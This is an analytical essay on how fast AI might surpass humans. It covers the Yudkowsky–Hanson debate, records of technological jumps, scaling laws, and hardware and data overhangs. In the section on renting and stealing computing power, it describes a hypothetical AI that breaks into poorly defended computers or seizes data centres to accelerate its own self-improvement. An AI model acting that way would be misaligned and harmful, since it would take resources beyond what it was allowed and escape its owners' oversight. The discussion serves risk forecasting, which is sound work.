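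Yudkowsky distinguished insights from cascades, in which one development makes the next possible. Farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debt, which led to writing. History sped up without anyone having to try harder, because each step made another easy step possible. He guessed that a cascade had also separated humans from chimpanzees: "We fell up the stairs, you might say." He expected programmers with insight into intelligence to gain a sudden advantage over those without it. Hanson agreed that some insights are very broad, but thought most are narrow.

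Bostrom made the claim more specific in *Superintelligence*. If programmers go a long time without finding one key insight, they will keep improving everything else in the meantime. Finding it could then take an AI from below human level to far above it, without any stage in between.

He also described how steady work could produce a similar surprise. Suppose an AI has a set of narrow expert methods and a separate general reasoning ability, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. The expert methods score 50 and never improve, while general reasoning starts at 1 and doubles every month. The AI's score stays at 50 for five months, then rises to 64 in the sixth and 128 in the seventh. This rise requires no insight, and anyone who had measured general reasoning separately would have expected it.

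The size of the last jump depends on how the parts of a system combine as well as on how many there are. Suppose a machine needs ten ideas to reach full performance. If each idea adds a tenth of that performance, the last one raises it from 90% to 100%. But if the machine does nothing until all ten are in place, the last one raises it from 0% to 100%. A thousand small ideas could therefore also produce a jump if none of them worked without the others.

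Most technologies are more like the first machine. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the dispute, gives the example of guns, which were at first worse than crossbows in several respects and improved through a long series of inventions. Nuclear weapons are more like the second, since a bomb without a chain reaction is useless. Yudkowsky expected AI to resemble the bomb. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes this as a belief in a "secret sauce", like the Wright brothers' discovery of how to make an aeroplane fly at all, rather than in enlarging a design that had failed.

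AI Impacts points out that people have invented many simple things, and few caused a jump. Even if intelligence turns out to be simple, a jump would need further explanation. Researchers may already have the essential algorithm and only need more computing power to run it, in which case no final insight remains to be found.

### Architecture against content

Hanson thought that minds were like Engelbart's office tools, which needed many small improvements. He illustrated this with New York. One estimate put the land in and around the city at $28 trillion in 2006, and most of that value came from how people had organised the place. A deep theory of cities could therefore be worth trillions, but nobody expects one. Cities work well because people have got many interdependent details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. But his comparison overlooks that an AI developer can build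 a new design from scratch and test it far more cheaply than anyone could rebuild New York.

The same belief led Hanson to defend Lenat's Cyc project. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program, EURISKO, that researchers overrated architecture. He thought AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little, so people should enter knowledge by hand until a program could read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, translated into their own formats. He added that if architecture was overrated, a takeoff caused by a better architecture was less likely.

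Yudkowsky denied that Cyc knew anything about the real world. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random string, then seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be able to do almost nothing. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. He also suggested that researchers should pursue whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be that ability.

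This last suggestion looks much better now than the defence of Cyc. Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of content, but wrong about how it would get it. Language models became capable by learning to predict ordinary writing, including encyclopedias, and nobody had to enter their knowledge as a list of facts.

The success of language models also makes Yudkowsky's test look less decisive. A model receives words as arbitrary numbers, much like his random strings, and then learns what to do with them from the patterns in a huge amount of text. Cyc may have failed less because its symbols were arbitrary than because it could learn so little from them.

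### Past growth and its causes

This disagreement stemmed from another about how to forecast. Hanson took an outside view, meaning he predicted new events from the record of similar past ones. He used the series of growth modes behind his forecast of a much faster economy as that record. The table combines the starting dates he gave in the debate with approximate doubling times from his other work.

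| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million years ago | 225,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

The three transitions sped up growth by factors of about 150, 250 and 60. If the next speedup falls within that range, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's own forecast of a week to a month fits better with an earlier paper of his, which put the present doubling time at about six years.

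Hanson also thought the next transition might be overdue. On these figures, the hunting economy doubled about nine times before farming began and the farming economy about eleven times before industry, while the industrial economy has already doubled about thirteen times. But three transitions are a very small sample, and he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

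Yudkowsky thought the outside view worked for familiar kinds of project, where people tend to be too optimistic and unexpected trouble is common. For something new, he preferred to reason about causes and draw only loose conclusions. In his argument with Kurzweil, for example, he said that much faster minds should speed up progress, but not by how much. Another of his examples was Socrates drinking hemlock. Someone could predict Socrates' death because other people had died of hemlock, or because they knew how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles. The second method works even if nobody has drunk hemlock before.

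Hanson answered that every forecast ignores some details, and that people should choose which ones to ignore based on their purpose. For example, they need to know a hammer's size and weight to decide whether it will fit in a toolkit, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. He trusted concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had devised his own.

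Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. As he understood it, the biggest accelerations should come from entirely new ways of producing good designs, such as natural selection or human culture. Changes to how those processes work, such as sex or writing, should cause the next biggest. But the arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have accelerated growth by similar amounts. He also doubted that writing had caused the farming transition, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help grow crops.

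Yudkowsky replied that growth in numbers was the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy could replace the old kind. If the supply of prey stayed the same, the wolf population would then be about 9% smaller, even though evolution had produced a better hunter. He was interested in how quickly better designs appear, which is much harder to see in the fossil record.

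His reply is reasonable, but it leaves few ways to test the theory against the past. Hanson's approach, by contrast, gives definite numbers but doesn't explain why the next transition should resemble the others. Alexander calls it "reference class tennis" when one side compares AI to the slow Industrial Revolution and the other to the sudden atomic bomb. One alternative is to count how often technologies improve in sudden jumps.

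### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

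The investigators found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of which were of at least a hundred years. Many of the earlier trends were too unclear to be sure that progress had broken from them, and only 14 of the 39 larger jumps were clear breaks. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%) and came from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
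| The *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
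| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which superconductors work | 140 |

The investigators deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general.

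The table gives only limited support to the idea that decisive insights cause jumps. Nuclear weapons and superconductors depended on new science, but the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun owed more to someone's willingness to build an extraordinary machine that turned out to have little practical use. Even the bomb required a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

Transatlantic flight resembles Bostrom's example of general reasoning overtaking expert methods. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean until 1919, when they were already about four times as fast as the fastest liner. It also found that jumps were much more common in trends for product features, such as the size of ships, than in all other trends, averaging 4.6 per trend against 0.7.

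The two AI trends in the sample had no jump of ten years or more. Chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in error rates, though there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with. Its success still persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, so an insight can change a field without causing a large jump on this measure.

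*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a higher estimate. It uses 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list to try to avoid selecting likely cases. In the author's judgment, 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the sample, were big. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, about 8% of technologies would have a large, clear jump at some point.

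The author suggested a 30% chance of such a jump for AI, with a yearly rate of about 2% if AI is the kind of technology that has one. Taken literally, these figures imply about a 5% chance in any given decade. They depend on one person's judgement, formed mostly from reading Wikipedia articles, and the author described the adjustment for AI as unprincipled. Still, by these estimates, jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

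Measuring jumps in years can also hide very large changes in a fast-moving field. In the discussion of *a prior for technological discontinuities*, one commenter imagined a secret AI project that spent $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate spending on computing had been growing, that ten-thousandfold increase would equal slightly less than four years of growth. AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity, but it could easily surprise everyone outside the project.

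Another commenter argued that almost any development looks continuous to someone with enough archives and hindsight, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. This is a good objection to assuming that a smooth graph guarantees warning. It gives less support to the insight premise, that progress will be sudden even for the people doing the research.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

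In October 2017, Yudkowsky took DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as good evidence for his side. The original AlphaGo had studied about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It used one neural network to choose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games, and after three days of training it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

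Yudkowsky wrote that the new program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and improved as a result, which was hard to reconcile with Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. He added that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, because reality was more extreme than his own position. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a later remark in which he noted that Go programs had improved this quickly without anything he would call a "seed AI", meaning an AI that improves itself.

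Hanson replied, fairly, that a single narrow game was weak evidence about how complex a generally intelligent machine would have to be. AlphaGo Zero used no human content, but it produced its own by playing 4.9 million games against itself. This worked because the rules of Go define every legal move and determine who has won. A program trained in medicine the same way would have no perfect simulation of a patient to practise on.

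Both kinds of learning have since proved useful. Language models first learn from what people have written, as Hanson's argument would suggest. Developers then train them to reason by having them attempt many math and programming problems and rewarding correct answers, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

### Scaling laws and abrupt abilities

Neither debater in 2008 expected progress to depend so heavily on making similar systems larger. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its developers use more computing power:

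error ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the error by about 11%, and a thousand times as much by about 29%. The pattern held while computing power grew more than a millionfold.

GPT-3 followed this pattern. It had 175 billion adjustable parameters, about ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had announced months before. But its prediction error was close to what the trend implied. In the discussion of *a prior for technological discontinuities*, one commenter called GPT-3 an almost central example of continuous progress. Another pointed out that a model could follow the trend in predicting text and still make a sudden advance in reasoning or programming.

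Something like this happened with arithmetic. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got about 80% right. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them "emergent abilities". If an ability needed for AI research appeared this way, a smooth average would give little warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^5, which rises from 3% to 59% as p rises from 50% to 90%. A test that accepts only perfect answers can therefore show a leap when the model has improved steadily at individual digits.

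This explains why some jumps appear, but it doesn't make them unimportant. Users need the whole program to work, and one wrong line may make it useless. A better reason to doubt a sudden takeoff is that AI research involves many different tasks. A model is unlikely to become reliable at all of them at the same time, unless they all depend on one ability it had lacked.

The broad record since then shows faster progress, with no single jump dominating the rise. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before. Even if each major insight sped up progress by that much, it would take about seven of them to make progress roughly a hundred times as fast.

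A defender of the insight premise can reply that the transformer and reasoning training were themselves major insights. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch from an older design to the transformer with most of the 2012 to 2023 improvement in training efficiency that they could explain. But this very important idea did not produce a correspondingly large jump. Its advantage grew as developers used more computing power, and when it was introduced, it beat the best previous system at translating English into German by only about two points on a hundred-point scale.

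Reasoning training had a more sudden effect. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in an American mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. This is the best recent evidence for the premise, because a new way of training quickly made a weak ability strong. But o1 improved much less at tasks such as editing prose. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments required an insight that would improve almost every ability at once, and none has done that so far.

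### Scoring the 2008 debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn looked for claims in the debate that later events could test. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, although a reader who weighed the topics differently might call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. 1a3orn also thought that Hanson's preference for tested concepts looked like a good policy.

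But Hanson made some large mistakes. The dates he gave for brain emulation have not passed, but his guess that it would come before other forms of machine intelligence now looks very doubtful. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't make a working mind. By then, AI systems could already hold conversations and write software. Cyc also never became the shared store of knowledge that Hanson thought other projects would want.

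Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and right that AI systems would get most of their information through learning. But he dismissed neural networks, which became the basis of nearly all leading AI systems. He expected a deep understanding of intelligence to come before capable AI. Companies instead built capable systems whose inner workings they understood poorly. He also expected good design to reduce the need for data, whereas the leading models were trained on a large share of the text on the internet.

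In 2017 Yudkowsky concluded that events had gone even further in his direction than he expected, which is hard to reconcile with 1a3orn's verdict. Yudkowsky was mainly judging how fast a machine could surpass people once its makers had a good method, and the results in Go strongly supported his view on that question. 1a3orn was judging a wider set of claims, including how people would build AI. Neither could assess the central prediction, about what happens once an AI does AI research without depending on people for its best ideas.

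## Hardware and data waiting for better software

A new idea could also cause a jump if the resources to exploit it already exist. For example, if the world has far more computing power than a human-level AI needs, whoever discovers how to build one can run it on an enormous scale from the first day. Yudkowsky and Bostrom called such unused resources an overhang, a term that covers four different things.

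| Kind of overhang | What lies unused | How it would speed up a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Idle computing power | Computers far more powerful than the new software needs | The AI's makers at once run a larger or faster version, or many copies |
| Obtainable computing power | Other people's computers | The AI rents them with money it earns, or breaks into them |
| Serial speed | Chips that take billions of steps a second, one after another | A well-designed AI thinks far faster than a brain |
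| Text and data | Writing and experimental results that no AI has absorbed | An AI that learns to read well gains centuries of knowledge in weeks |

Bostrom called the data waiting for better software "content overhang". *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes the most extreme case of waiting hardware, in which AIs are copied across the world's computers until they outnumber people and perhaps think thousands or millions of times as fast.

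Yudkowsky thought the stock of idle computing power was already huge in 2008. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated twenty years earlier that the supercomputers of 2008 would match a human brain. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a person needed far less computing power than that, and could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. People were using roughly a billion personal computers at the time, so if he was right, the right program could have created a billion such minds. He admitted that his guess had "no real numbers behind it".

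### Why late software would bring a bigger jump

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) make the fullest argument about idle computing power in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They started from a forecast by Moravec and others that computers more powerful than a brain would become cheap within several decades, that the software would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060.

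*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a summary of a talk, gives a reason to doubt that better software would readily follow better hardware. Computing power had risen a billionfold since 1970 without a matching improvement in AI, so progress might depend on rare ideas that a larger workforce can't find much sooner.

If hardware is the obstacle to human-level AI, the first such AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will be able to run few further copies, so the takeoff can go only as fast as new hardware becomes available. If software is the obstacle, computers keep getting cheaper while developers work on the software. Suppose that a project can just afford the hardware for one human-level AI but doesn't yet have the software, and that the price of computing halves every eighteen months.

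| Years until the software arrives | Copies the same budget can then run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 15 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 |

The number of copies depends heavily on how fast hardware prices fall. If prices take two and a half years to halve, a fifteen-year delay gives 64 copies instead of 1,000.

Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. People who think AI software is very difficult should therefore expect a more sudden takeoff than optimists do. He considered slowing Moore's law as a precaution but doubted that anyone would want to. Another option was to speed up brain emulation so that it arrived while hardware was still scarce. But if neuroscience delayed emulation, the same hardware surplus would build up.

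The argument assumes that researchers leave the growing surplus of computing power unused while they look for the missing idea. That assumption failed with neural networks, because developers produce the software by training it, and training uses as much computing power as they can get. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a brain. A supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, and a single Nvidia chip reached it in 2022. By this estimate the hardware has been ready for eighteen years, which is the situation Shulman and Sandberg feared, but developers have spent much of the surplus on training systems that are still below human level in some respects. A late and fairly smooth takeoff is therefore more plausible than it looked in 2010.

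### One large mind or many small ones

Developers can spend extra computing power on a larger model, a faster one or more copies. Yudkowsky expected little from copies. In his 2008 posts, he wrote that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who have divided a field's papers among them can't connect the contents directly, as one scientist who has read them all can. He argued that if separate minds were more efficient, humans would have evolved four chimpanzee heads that quarreled with each other.

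Yudkowsky's best example, in his 2013 report, is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team. More than fifty thousand people joined the team at some point, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's rough count, the team had about 10^18 synapses, the connections between neurons, to Kasparov's 10^14. Yudkowsky thought the team was at a disadvantage because its members could exchange only words. A player who had analysed a position couldn't copy that state of mind into a hundred others and have each explore a different line of play.

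In a footnote, Yudkowsky said the example was substantially weaker evidence because Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forums during the game. The team was also handicapped because most of its voters were poor players, though Yudkowsky acknowledged that it played far better than its best individual members. AIs would not have this handicap, since they could copy their strongest player, and five thousand Kasparovs might well beat one.

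Tests of AI models suggest that running more copies helps, with diminishing returns. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring method raised it to 93%. Many copies can therefore partly substitute for a better mind where a good answer is easy to recognise. Good answers are often harder to recognise in open-ended research, so Yudkowsky's doubt applies more strongly there.

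### Billions of steps a second

Yudkowsky saw speed as a subtler overhang. A 2 GHz processor takes two billion steps a second, whereas a neuron fires about a hundred times a second at best. Neuroscientists infer that whatever a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, which is known as the "hundred-step rule". Yudkowsky suspected that the brain uses billions of neurons at once mostly to make up for this slowness. A well-designed AI on a medium-sized cluster might think much faster than a person while using less total computing power. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware to run it at far more than human speed may already exist when the software is ready.

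Sequence matters because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. As Yudkowsky put it, nobody could invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He calculated that people talking nonstop for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would produce a conversation about 10^12 remarks long. By comparison, a processor performs about 10^14 steps in a day.

By 2013, however, he no longer thought faster hardware was very likely to be a key factor throughout an intelligence explosion. Processors had gained little serial speed since 2004, and he expected more from better algorithms. Fast minds may also have to wait for slow equipment. He wrote that astronomers who thought at double speed might only be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are usually limited by researchers' thinking time rather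 than by instruments.

Comparing clock speeds makes this overhang look much larger than it has turned out to be. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its models gave each user about 20 tokens, or word fragments, a second. A chip runs about 90 million clock cycles between one token and the next, because it must fetch billions of numbers from memory and work through dozens of layers in order. People speak at three or four tokens a second, so the model is about six times as fast. Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips, ran the biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 969 tokens a second in 2024, nearly 300 times the speed of speech.

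So some of the serial overhang remains, but it is a factor of hundreds at most, not millions. Using it to speed up one copy usually means running fewer copies, because a chip works most efficiently when it serves many users at once.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just finished training one already owns enough hardware to run many copies. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text, and running the finished model takes about two. The computing power used to train a model on D tokens could therefore generate about 3D tokens, whatever the model's size.

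The leading American companies don't publish the figures needed for this calculation, but DeepSeek has. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia chips for about 54 days. The same cluster could then in theory generate

3 × 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 54 days ≈ 9.5 million tokens a second.

Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model. DeepSeek reported that a server with eight such chips produced about 14,800 tokens a second in ordinary use, which comes to about 3.8 million a second for the whole cluster. The cluster could therefore run about 190,000 copies of the model day and night, each producing 20 tokens a second.

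In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. DeepSeek's cluster would have drawn about 3 megawatts. If Colossus 2 used the same chips as DeepSeek's cluster, it could run about 60 million copies of V3, or 6 million copies of a model that needed ten times as much computing power. Its chips are newer and do more work per watt, so the true numbers are probably higher.

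This gap is the clearest surviving form of idle computing power, and it means that many copies of the first AI able to replace a human researcher will soon be running. But companies could already run earlier models in similar numbers, so the amount of AI labour jumps only if the new model is suddenly much better than the last one. If the previous model could do 95% of a researcher's work, millions of copies of it will already have done most of the easy work.

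The copies also compete for chips with everything else a company does. If 190,000 researchers fill the whole cluster, none of it is left for their experiments. DeepSeek's figures come from short exchanges, averaging about 5,000 tokens of earlier text, and a copy working on a large research project needs much more memory.

### Renting, stealing and running out

To show how obtaining more computing power could speed up an AI's self-improvement, Yudkowsky imagined in Hanson and Yudkowsky an AI that runs on a thousand processors and expects to need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a huge number of machines and uses half of them to earn the rent. Yudkowsky supposed that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and each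 later improvement would take effect across far more hardware, which might be enough to start a chain reaction. By comparison, he noted, the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, while an AI might gain five thousand times the hardware in five minutes.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* objects that an AI running on stolen computers could probably spare no more than 10% of them for basic research. That would be a small loss in Yudkowsky's example. A thousandfold gain in computing power, at the same rate of return, would still make the AI 5.6 times as fast and cut the fifty years to nine.

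The size of modern models is a more serious obstacle. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes of memory, while a typical home computer has 16. Splitting the model across thousands of homes would leave each part waiting for data from the others. An AI this large would have to take over data centres, whose owners pay a great deal for the chips and would probably notice that they had lost the use of them.

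Renting has become harder for the same reason. Bostrom calculated in 2014 that an AI that fitted on one personal computer could expand a thousandfold or more for a million dollars, but he warned that one needing a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. The leading systems are now well beyond the scale he warned about. A thousand clusters the size of Colossus 2 would use about twice as much electricity as the United States does on average.

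Companies have been buying chips about as fast as they can. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a *Financial Times* count that Tom's Hardware reported. Fortune later reported that Amazon had raised its planned investment to about $220 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $89 billion in the three months to late July.

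Even that has not met demand. C. C. Wei, the head of the chipmaker TSMC, said in January 2026 that customers had told him their bottleneck was TSMC's chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but that its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about eighty-fold in the first quarter. Some chips do sit idle, but they would not help an AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in November 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked data centres with enough power.

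These shortages limit how much an AI could gain by taking other people's hardware. If its owner already has a tenth of the world's AI chips, seizing the rest would multiply its computing power by only ten. Yudkowsky's ten-thousandfold gain requires an AI that starts with little hardware, which now seems unlikely for the first system that can do AI research.

A company can still redirect its own chips. Most of them are serving customers or running experiments at any given time, and managers could move them to a promising new model within days. That might give the model several times as much computing power, but the company would lose sales and have to cancel research.

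### Text that models have already read

Bostrom illustrated content overhang with TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages. He imagined a much later successor that read as fast as TextRunner and understood as much as a ten-year-old. Within a few weeks it would master the Library of Congress and know far more than any human being. The example assumes that the AI reaches roughly human ability before it has absorbed the library.

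Language models learned to understand text by training on large amounts of it, rather than learning to understand it first and reading widely afterward. At 100,000 words each, the roughly 25 million catalogued books in the Library of Congress would come to about 3.3 trillion tokens. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, about eleven times as much.

Developers have not yet used all the available text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of public text were useful for training, and expected developers to exhaust them sometime between 2026 and 2032. But a model that has read 36 trillion tokens gains much less from the next 36 trillion than from the first. Companies also hold private records and recordings that nobody has trained on, which may be valuable for particular jobs. Training on this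 remaining data would not take a model from a ten-year-old's general knowledge to a scholar's in a few weeks, because models already have a scholar's knowledge.

A different data overhang may remain, because models learn inefficiently from text. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Qwen3's training text contained about 27 trillion, or 270,000 times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because a child also learns from sight, touch and conversation. Still, a method that learned even a hundred times as efficiently could get much more out of the existing text. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that people also fail to learn as much as they could from experimental data.

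In biology, for example, better software made a sudden advance possible with data that anyone could have used. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 out of 100 in the main contest for predicting the shapes of proteins, far ahead of any earlier program. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over some fifty years.

The same case counts against the later steps of Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, in which nanotechnology comes soon after protein structure prediction. Six years after AlphaFold 2, that nanotechnology has not arrived. This doesn't refute his argument, because he was describing a superintelligence that would use the solution to design new machines, which is much harder than predicting the shapes of natural proteins. But predicting protein structures was clearly not the main obstacle to nanotechnology.

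### Better use of the chips already installed

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky responded to the objection that the first advanced AI might already be using much of the world's computing power. He argued that an AI that needs so much hardware probably has poor algorithms, and therefore has more to gain from better ones. He also thought that deliberately starting an AI on vast amounts of hardware to keep it slow might not slow its overall growth. He was unsure about this, but his argument is the best defence of the overhang premise today, because chips that are fully occupied now would become an overhang if someone found a way to do the same work with a hundredth of them.

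The brain gives a rough idea of how much computation better software could save. Carlsmith estimates that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 times as many. Carlsmith considers values up to a hundred times lower or higher than his main estimate plausible, so the ratio could be as low as 5 or as high as 50,000. The brain also starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, so the comparison understates the computation behind its learning. Nobody knows whether the brain is close to the limit of how efficiently a system can learn.

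*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the distance to such limits as one of the main unknowns, and assumes that progress slows as software approaches them. A 500-fold saving amounts to about nine doublings of software efficiency, which would be a very large gain on existing chips. An idle computer can be used as soon as the right program exists, but each of these doublings would require more research, and how long they would take depends on the uncertain returns to that research.

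The savings also take effect at different speeds. If someone cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold, DeepSeek's cluster could run 1.9 million copies instead of 190,000, possibly within days. A tenfold cut in the compute needed for training would help only after the next training run.

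## Optimization power over recalcitrance in Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) expressed the speed of a takeoff as optimization power, the effort that goes into improving an AI, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. Cheaper training, spare chips, the discovery of a missing insight or an AI's own research could each speed up a takeoff by raising the first or lowering the second. In the book's fourth chapter, he considered how the two might change as a machine passes the human level, and concluded that a takeoff, if it occurs, "will likely be explosive".

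### Slow, moderate and fast

In Bostrom's scheme, a takeoff starts when a machine matches a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014. The machine later matches the combined intellect of everyone alive at that date, and the takeoff ends when it reaches "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond that. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last.

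| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try several approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties, build new security systems |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the systems they already have, with little time for analysis |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond setting off responses they had prepared in advance |

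The categories don't quite meet. Three weeks falls between fast and moderate, though in his next chapter Bostrom counts weeks as fast.

Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he admitted that nothing so large had ever happened so quickly outside myth and religion. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took at least decades and mostly much longer. Fast and moderate takeoffs together span minutes to years, so a two-year takeoff would fit his prediction without being a hard takeoff.

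### The fraction

Bostrom's equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality, so an hour from a good researcher counts for more than an hour from a poor one. Recalcitrance is the effort a given gain requires. If a project doubles its effort and progresses no faster, recalcitrance has doubled. Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative" because he had no units for any of its terms.

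Recalcitrance can fall as well as rise. Bostrom compared this to solving a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because few places are left to put them.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high on most routes to superintelligence that don't use machines. A better diet helps only people who were badly fed, and selecting embryos for intelligence has no effect until the children grow up. Despite the vast effort people put into improving organisations, he estimated that humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

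### Why machines might become easier to improve

Bostrom argued that reaching the human level and going beyond it are separate problems, and that the second could be easier even though it starts from a more capable machine. His clearest case is brain emulation. The first emulation might require an industrial hall full of scanning machines, but improving it afterward would mostly involve software. Programmers could add neurons to one part of the cortex and see what happened, or scan people with different talents. Progress would slow again once they had tried the obvious changes, and it might also slow for political reasons, for instance if the emulations campaigned for a minimum wage or for limits on copying them.

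Bostrom was less sure how hard AI algorithms would be to improve. They might be very easy to improve if programmers had been missing one key insight, or if general reasoning was about to overtake a set of expert methods. People might also overestimate recalcitrance because they see every machine below the human level as equally stupid.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran an online reading group on the book in 2014. A comment on *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on this chapter, objects that only the missing insight would make an AI easier to improve, and that the other two arguments describe how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high.

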